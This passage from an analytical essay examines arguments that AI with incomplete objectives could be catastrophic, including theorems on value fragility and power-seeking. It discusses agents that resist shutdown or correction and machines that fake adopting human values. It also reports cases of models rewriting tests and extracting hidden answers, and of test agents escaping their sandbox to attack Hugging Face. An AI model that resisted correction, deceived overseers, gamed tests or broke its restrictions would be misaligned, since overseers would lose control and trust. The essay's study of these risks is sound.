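In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few power cuts and good results in simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limits. It also changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer small power cuts but a serious risk of a catastrophic one. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many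 possible tricks to list in advance.

Their first theorem gives the minimum as

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(v, b)

where the left-hand side is the number of bits that the agent's objective r̂ carries about what the designer really wants, r*. On the right, v is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities v and b:

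D(v, b) = v × log₂(v / b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) / (1 − b))

An agent that knew its environment could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. The outcome's *attainability* is that maximum averaged over the environments the agent might face. In the formula, p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.01. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. The other factor can make this enormous:

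| Attainability (p) | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| One in a quadrillion | 290 terabytes |

Attainability matters because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments, each allowing a different set of outcomes, and one outcome in a hundred is safe. The objective has to guide the agent to a safe outcome in whichever environment it encounters. Even a 50% success rate requires about 2.3 bits of information per environment, or 2,300 bits in all. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which needs more entries when each entry is less likely to be usable.

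Developers train large language models on trillions of words, which take up terabytes, so 290 megabytes is not prohibitive. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum reaches ten terabytes only when attainability falls to about one in 34 trillion. Reducing b has much less effect. Lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to about 9.

The comparison with training data makes the designers' task look easier than it is. Only information about preferences counts, and much of the training text has nothing to do with what people want. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so an objective that meets it may still be unsafe.

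Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They say that one outcome, meaning a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the first seems higher than needed to identify a safe outcome. If one record in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one, even if each record fills a terabyte. It would take terabytes only if an outcome's safety depended on nearly every detail.

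### Learning from similar outcomes

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one outcome is good therefore learns nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single line in a log file. Real preferences are far from independent. Someone who learns that people dislike floods in one town can be fairly sure that they dislike floods in the next.

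To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose the record of each outcome includes 45 coin tosses that the agent cannot influence. No agent can then produce any particular record with a probability above 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion. With the same threshold and baseline, the theorem requires at least ten terabytes of information about human preferences, even though nobody cares how the coins land.

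The second theorem relaxes the assumption. Marklund and colleagues sort outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If we put all the records that differ only in their coin tosses into one group, the agent can reach that group however the coins land. If nothing else prevents the agent from reaching it, p is 1 and the minimum drops from ten terabytes to 2.3 bits.

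Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping will help much in practice. They expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable, so that when one outcome in a group is impossible, the others usually are too. The group is then as hard to reach as any of its members. This is plausible in cases such as a drought, which will rule out most similar plans for a green city if it rules out one. Their expectation is wrong for the coin tosses, because only one sequence of heads and tails will occur and every other record in the group is unattainable.

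So the minimum is prohibitive only if the world can turn out in a vast number of ways that call for separate judgements about what people want. Marklund and colleagues do not estimate that number, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Even the second theorem does not allow an agent to infer anything about one group from another, as a language model does when it handles a request it has never seen.

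A defender of fragility can reply that this kind of inference works near familiar cases and fails far from them. That is the extremal Goodhart argument again. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues show what follows if generalisation fails almost completely, but the main dispute is about whether it does. (Their third theorem, on the benefits of limiting an agent's capability, belongs with the restraints in premise 6.)

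One comment under *On the fragility of values* suggests that the method of transmitting values is fragile, not the values themselves. Someone who hears a twelve-digit telephone number once and then writes it down will probably make a mistake, but she will probably get it right if she writes each digit as she hears it and can ask for corrections. On this view, only designers who must load a complete objective in a single attempt need to fear small errors. The argument holds only if people notice the errors while the agent still accepts corrections.

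### Small differences between people

Carlsmith objects that if small differences in values lead to disaster under extreme optimisation, then people should also be a danger to one another. He has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one in which people live in machines that simulate a happy life. Yudkowsky thinks both futures have lost their value, so by his standard these friends would be as bad as a machine that makes paperclips.

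Closer agreement may not be enough either. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups often belong to the same communities and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure could regard each other's perfect worlds as worthless. Carlsmith takes this reasoning to its extreme by imagining someone who cannot trust even his own future self, because he might read a book or fall in love and end up with slightly different values.

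The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take any line. After that, one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Almost every moral system condemns stealing from the poor, because the people who devised these systems worked from the same familiar cases, but the systems disagree when someone follows them to extremes.

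A defender of the view that value is fragile could answer that people would come to agree on values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself has given a reason to doubt it for AI. Failed predictions lead an agent to correct its false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to people.

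Defenders of the fragility of value could answer this objection by accepting that nearly every human being would make a disastrous ruler of the universe, but that is hard to believe. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a good future, far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation, and defenders need to explain why an AI trained on human writing and judgements must fall outside that range. They can point out that people share bodies, genes and upbringings that an AI lacks. This is a reason to expect an AI's values to differ from ours more than people's values differ from each other, but it does not establish how large a difference would be disastrous.

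### Power and the amount of optimisation

People already live with neighbours whose values differ from theirs. Carlsmith attributes this partly to shared norms, but also to laws, incentives and limits on what any one person can do. No neighbour has power over the whole universe, so nobody has to find out what one would do with it. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power, and that the frightening part is an agent that becomes a dictator and optimises everything as hard as it can.

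He warns that a balance of power may not be enough to protect people. A world divided between AIs that maximise staples and AIs that maximise drawing pins has a balance of power, but it may have no place for people. If agents indifferent to human welfare hold nearly all the power, people will probably fare badly, even if no single agent rules. Those who hold human values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need all of it.

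A comment under Carlsmith's essay accepts this but rejects the stronger claim that every additional powerful agent with different values makes a person worse off. Population growth adds billions of people with different values and reduces each person's share of power. Yet the commenter doubts that he would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because other people trade, invent things and keep agreements. Extending this comparison to AIs depends on their joining the same economy and culture, and the commenter concedes that it could fail if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

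How much error is enough for disaster also depends on how the agent's score rises with resources. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its weight to staples and 1% to human welfare, and both use the same resources at the same rate. It will spend everything on staples if its score rises in direct proportion to the resources spent on each, but it will spend 1% on people if its score rises with the logarithm of those resources. One per cent of a galaxy would be more than enough for everyone alive today, so a badly wrong logarithmic objective could still leave people very well off. Carlsmith similarly asks whether designers could make an AI's values "saturate", so that further resources add little to its score.

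## What self-improvement and the pursuit of power add

The same omission can do far more harm in a strong agent than in a weak one. Suppose the factory's planning system can only recommend plans. If it recommends a plan that would ruin the river, the manager rejects it and an engineer adds the river to the objective, which takes an afternoon. If the system can instead sign contracts, hire builders and run the site, all faster than the manager can read her messages, it ruins the river before she finds out. By then it may also have made its objective difficult to change.

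Premise 5 is about this difference. A more capable agent can push the world further towards what its objective rewards, and it may also prevent people from stopping it or repairing the damage. Neth's remedy for a faulty proxy is to stop the agent once things start getting worse, but this works only while people can still stop it.

### Goals that help with almost any objective

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, preferred the term "instrumental goals" because "drive" suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want, not because they have a drive to file them.

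The reasoning starts from a simple fact about maximising. Let S be the set of plans that an agent can carry out, and let S′ be a larger set that includes all of S. Then

max EU over S′ ≥ max EU over S

whatever the objective is, because the agent can ignore the extra plans. If the extra plans cost nothing and nobody else reacts to them, having them never lowers the agent's best expected score. Anything that adds good plans is therefore useful for many different objectives.

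An agent can have a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose the factory system expects to produce 200 units a day for another 1,000 days, but there is a 10% chance that engineers will permanently switch it off tomorrow and close the factory. Preventing this is worth up to 20,000 units to the system, or 100 days of output. If a replacement would produce 199 units a day, preventing the shutdown is worth only 100 units. The incentive depends on what the agent expects to happen after it is switched off, and is strongest when people want to switch the agent off because they reject what it is doing.

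Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It resists being unplugged, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

Most objectives also require energy, matter, space and computing time, and an agent can usually do better with more of them. Bostrom argues that this holds even for a superintelligence that cares only about one small region. It could use resources from elsewhere to build computers to plan the region's affairs and defences to protect it. If it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could reach much of the observable universe by launching just one. People need many of the same resources, and their bodies are made of matter that an agent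 could use. An agent will trade for what it wants if taking it by force would leave the agent worse off, but this can change as the agent becomes stronger.

Greater ability is useful for similar reasons. Improving its own algorithms helps an agent do better at every later task, so Omohundro expects it to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden calculations. This would make the system harder to understand for the people supervising it.

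But more intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice might also have little reason to become more intelligent. Bostrom thinks the incentive to do so would be very strong for an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future according to its own preferences.

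### Most objectives favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalised part of this reasoning mathematically. A small example illustrates the argument. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, in which the agent is switched off. The right door leads to three other end states, from which the agent can choose. The agent will stay in its end state forever and cares only about the reward there.

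Suppose we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies behind the right door three times in four. With 99 end states behind the right door, the best one would be there 99 times in 100. An agent can therefore avoid being switched off without any special wish to do so, because being off is one state among many and few objectives rank it first.

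The theorems do not require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest number behind the right door. Whenever an assignment favours the left door, swapping the left state's reward with that of a particular state on the right produces an assignment that favours the right door. Turner and colleagues use such swaps to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for at least half of the possible reassignments of any objective's rewards.

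They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s it is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over possible reward functions, V* is the highest total reward an agent could obtain starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward keeps its value with each step of delay. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random draws.

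Turner and colleagues apply the result to a version of Pac-Man without the usual scoring. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends, while other directions lead to thousands of possible end states. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore stay alive. An agent that maximises only the reward from its next step may not tend to do so.

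Turner and colleagues' results are narrower than Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. The proofs cover only agents that choose optimally in environments with a finite number of states, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

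### Why counting objectives may mislead

Training does not pick an objective at random. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we assign the four values to the outcomes in every possible order, one of the crimes is the best option in 18 of the 24 assignments, the same proportion as in the example of the two doors. But his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some sets of values far more likely than others, so it isn't just luck that he is not a criminal. An AI's training might also make some sets of values far more likely than others.

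Thorstad also questions how the theorems count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state behind the left door with a network of 97 states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. There are now 100 possible end states, and if their rewards are random, the best one is behind the left door 97% of the time. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, people could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states like these. But a sensible agent might see that the states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states would be little help in predicting what the agent will do, including in the original example with one shutdown state.

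A defender of the theorems can answer that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. This seems right, but we would then need to know something about the agent's objective, and the theorems were supposed to apply without that knowledge.

Later work tries to take training into account. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This argument is closer to what people need to know, but its relevance still depends on which compatible goals training tends to produce. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and that nobody yet knows whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

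Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and still finds weaker tendencies than Bostrom does. He uses decision theory to show that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random, so with four options a probability of 26% would be enough. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give the prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. He also finds that agents may favour choices that keep options open, but disempowering people might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

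Even a strong tendency to seek power may not lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This comparison is less reassuring about an agent whose objective gives people no weight. Such an agent might still spare people because fighting them would use a lot of resources or because they are useful, but these reasons could disappear as its abilities grew.

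The objections weaken predictions about unknown agents more than they weaken the argument from omitted values. If we know that an agent wants as much factory output as possible, we can work out that energy and machines would help it without considering other objectives. The agent would have a reason to acquire those resources even if the theorems were irrelevant to trained AI. It is still uncertain whether training will produce agents with such open-ended objectives.

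### Why a maximiser would keep its objective

An agent judges a proposed change to its objective by the objective it has at the time. Suppose the factory's engineers want to give the river its proper weight in the system's objective. The system would then choose plan A, with an expected output of 100 points, instead of plan B, with an expected output of 200. Because it still compares the plans by output alone, it refuses the change, even if it understands that people would prefer the new objective.

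The system has a reason to resist the correction because the correction would change its later choices, which is why the engineers want to make it. The more output the corrected system would give up to protect the river, the stronger that reason is. An objective can therefore remain fixed even when the code that contains it is easy to edit.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Before the agent abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to pursue it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own, so the agent is not irrational at either time. That may be true of rational agents in general, but it is less persuasive about a maximiser in the sense used here. A maximiser has to choose whether to accept the engineers' change while the old objective is still in force, and that objective ranks accepting below refusing.

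### When changing the objective pays

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions in which an agent would change its own goals. Its objective might be about those goals, such as wanting to become motivated by compassion. A complicated objective might also take so much memory to store that the agent deletes parts it does not expect to need. The most important exceptions involve other agents.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, identify three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its objective:

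- The agent expects the change to produce a better result by its old objective.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe at least part of its objective.

The first condition can be met when other agents respond to the agent's objective itself. Otherwise, the agent could keep its old objective and copy any useful behaviour that a new one would produce. Suppose a paperclip maximiser promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, rewarding her would use resources that could become paperclips, so it would break its promise. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses to help. If the machine visibly changes its objective to penalise broken promises heavily, Alice can trust it, and it may end up with more paperclips.

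An agent can also gain an advantage in bargaining or conflict by changing its own objective. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes its objective so that it would hate to receive less than $80, it will probably get $80. If both do this, neither gets anything. An agent could also protect itself against blackmail by making itself averse to giving in. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could even give itself an intense dislike of green paperclips, so that its enemies make them to hurt it and thereby serve its original objective.

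The possibility most relevant to human safety is that an agent might adopt human values to avoid being switched off. Suppose people intend to switch off a machine that would otherwise make 1,000 paperclips. If it gave real weight to human welfare, they would let it run and it would make 400, so the change is worthwhile by its old objective. The machine could instead pretend to change. If it had a 30% chance of getting away with this, it could expect only 300 paperclips, so a real change would be better. At a 50% chance it could expect 500, and pretending would be better. The machine therefore has reason to adopt human values sincerely only if people are good enough at telling when it is lying.

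Miller and colleagues accept that an agent that quickly became the most powerful in existence would probably not change its objective, because it would not need anyone's trust. An agent with a few comparable rivals would probably make some changes. In an extremely competitive world, many agents might abandon most of their original objectives and converge on nearly the same one, suited to winning their peers' cooperation. That objective would not necessarily include human values.

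A series of useful changes to an agent's objective can also end badly by the original standard. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts an objective that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its objective. They agree because, by their shared objective, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser now opposes paperclips, after two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time. It could have prevented this by including a rule in its first change against later changes that its original objective would reject. The thumbtack maximiser, in turn, might not trust a partner whose new fondness for thumbtacks could easily disappear at the next change. People who relied on a bargain with an AI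 for their safety would have the same reason to doubt that its concern for them would last.

### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good argued that machines could design ever better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. If so, the danger could grow quickly. His argument makes repeated improvement plausible, but whether improvement speeds up depends on how quickly the design problems become harder.

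Suppose a system does research at a speed proportional to its ability, and the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months. If the next doubling required the same amount of research, the improved system would finish it in six months. If it required three times as much, the system would need 18 months.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the first four doublings, in months |
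|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the first row, the model implies an infinite number of doublings within 24 months, but in practice some physical limit would stop the process. An intelligence explosion would require a great deal of acceleration before reaching that limit. Growing difficulty does not rule out such acceleration, since research still speeds up in the second row. In the third row, ability doubles every year without any acceleration, and in the fourth, progress slows even though each machine is better than the last.

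Thorstad disputes such an explosion in a separate paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that physical constraints limit improvements in hardware. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the quantities engineers know how to improve, such as computing power. These are reasons to expect something closer to the third or fourth row of the table, but they do not establish which row is right. Thorstad argues that those who predict an explosion have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim.

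It is easy to underestimate how much the work still done by people would slow research down. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast, compared with ten times as fast if AI did 90%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when little of the work still depended on people.

Developers already use AI coding agents to build AI, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of the process Good described. But Good's argument depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner, and even a rapid rise in AI's share of the work would not establish that. Suppose AI went from doing almost none of a company's research to doing a quarter of it within six months, and did its part instantly. Research would still go only about a third faster.

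### If improvement is gradual

Premise 5 combines a claim about how capable agents will become with a claim about how fast they will improve. Much of the danger depends only on how capable they become. An agent whose ability doubled every three years would be about a thousand times as able after 30 years, if we can measure ability this way. Its slow improvement would not make an omission in its objective less harmful, or change its reasons for acquiring resources or resisting correction.

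Slow improvement makes one sudden, decisive failure less likely. People would have time to find and repair omissions in weaker systems' goals before building stronger systems. Several developers would probably have systems of similar ability, so no single agent could ignore the others. This would strengthen the reasons Miller and colleagues give for adopting other agents' values. If people used this time well, they might never face an agent that was both badly misaligned and beyond their control.

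But time helps only if people can recognise the problem and still act on it. A company might hand over its accounts to an AI system one year, its purchasing the next and its factories the year after, until it could no longer operate without the system. The company might have been able to reverse each step at the time, but not the whole series afterwards. Competition could push other companies to do the same.

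An agent might also behave well while it depended on people. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates because people supply its computers. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. If such an agent improved gradually over decades, it could build up a long record of good behaviour, but only from the time when it still needed human help.

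## What trained AI systems have done with incomplete goals

No AI system has yet pursued an incomplete goal with the power that the argument assumes, so nobody can test its conclusion directly. But the same reasoning makes predictions about weaker systems, which researchers can observe:

- As a system optimises a proxy harder, true performance should rise at first and fall later.
- More capable systems should exploit the gaps in a proxy more.
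- Systems should neglect whatever the proxy omits when this raises their score.

The evidence is strongest for the rise and fall, and more mixed for the other two predictions.

### Better, then worse

Developers who train a language model on human preferences ask people to compare a sample of answers, because people cannot rate every one. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those comparisons. They then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, which are a proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise against this proxy too hard.

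Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

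With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues let d stand for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started. The gold score R then followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

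Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. (These values are only an illustration.)

| Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

A score of 0 is the original model's average. In this example the decline is slow, and it would take a pool of about 24 million answers before using the proxy to pick one was no better than picking at random.

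The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also showed that ordinary noise could not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random error, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than it raised the proxy score.

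There is some evidence that people, and not only gold reward models, see this decline. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* cites a 2020 experiment in which optimising too hard against a reward model produced text summaries that people judged to be worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

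*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It reports that performance can "plateau or degrade" beyond a certain amount of optimisation, so performance need not fall. None of these experiments reproduced the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. They support the claim that a proxy stops being useful under enough optimisation, but don't show how bad outcomes become after that.

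### Whether stronger systems exploit gaps more

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for the true reward and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four cases.

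One traffic simulation uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The agent controls a car that is about to join a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could keep moving fast, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck. The change in behaviour was abrupt, so someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had no warning of it.

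The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. Three of them gave the right considerations the wrong weights, which fits the earlier finding that a mildly wrong weight is safer than an omission. But we cannot estimate how common such failures are from nine proxies that the researchers invented themselves. One of these four, which gave too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid, also eventually reduced true reward when the researchers trained the agent for longer instead of enlarging its network.

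Gao and colleagues, however, found that a larger language model did not exploit a proxy reward model more than a smaller one did. They optimised models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model gave better answers throughout.

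### Tests that no honest program can pass

Coding agents allow a more direct study, because a program can pass its tests without doing what the customer asked. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from two established sets of coding problems and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the test passes only if it returns 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. A model could pass only by disobeying these instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

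The tasks were 349 repairs to real software and 103 hard programming puzzles. Each task came in two versions, one with a single altered test and one with an extra test that contradicted an existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs with an altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with an altered test. Some models rewrote the tests. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

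More capable models generally cheated more on the repairs. Part of this pattern may come from how Zhong and colleagues measured cheating, since they counted a weak model as honest if it tried to cheat and failed. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7, so a developer can apparently make a model both more capable and less inclined to cheat.

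The rate of cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under the strictest ones. The loosest version told the model to "pass all tests", so passing them by cheating could reasonably count as following the instructions. Giving models an approved way to hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory repairs from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating therefore seems to happen because the model has learned always to produce a finished answer and has no acceptable way to report that none exists.

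By 2026 cheating had become common enough to spoil a prominent measurement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules:

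| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that cheating is usually counted as failure. But METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it cautions that the wording of its prompts can also affect the cheating rate.

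GPT-5.6 Sol is considerably more capable than GPT-5, so its record fits the prediction that stronger systems exploit gaps in their goals more, but the newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* do not fit it. Developers change training methods as well as capability from one model to the next, and comparisons between released models cannot separate the two effects.

### What happens to the aims left out

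Two of the proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* omitted part of the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules. True reward depended on public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, when few people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network did well on health and the economy, but the public might not accept such early restrictions. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy measured the risk to the patient's health but not the cost of treatment, and true reward again fell.

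These are losses by the researchers' standard, but not obviously disasters. Someone who cared mainly about health, for example, would prefer the larger network's pandemic policy.

In the game Riverraid, researchers rewarded an agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, but took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points for the checkpoints they passed. Omitting the score from the agent's reward did no harm in these cases, because pursuing that reward happened to raise the score too. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without moving forward.

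Language models sometimes neglect aims that they have been given. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave four simple balancing tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now superseded. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. Both could usually keep a single quantity near its target, but they did worse with two.

In one task, the model had ten units to divide between two uses at each step, with diminishing returns from both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly for the first few steps, then gradually shifted towards one use. From step 11 to step 100, it gave that use all ten units. In another task, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets. GPT-4o mini began adding 10 units to one of them, then 15, 20 and 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its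 target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that language models may look balanced while remaining biased towards maximising a single quantity without limit, but their results do not establish this. At every step, the researchers told the model what reward it had just earned, and the reward fell when a quantity went too far above its target. A model maximising that reward would have stopped increasing the quantity. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models copied the pattern of their recent actions, and this fits the sequence 10, 15, 20, 25 well. Most of the other patterns they describe, such as pointless oscillation between the same few numbers, also look more like repetition than attempts to maximise something.

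The models also succeeded in some runs, and an explicit reminder to balance the two uses improved their performance markedly. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta ask in a companion post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, whether the failures are mainly limits of ability. If so, the failures should become rarer as models improve, the opposite of what the argument from omitted values predicts.

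### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many got around both restrictions, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

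METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. A shorter account with the same title by one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

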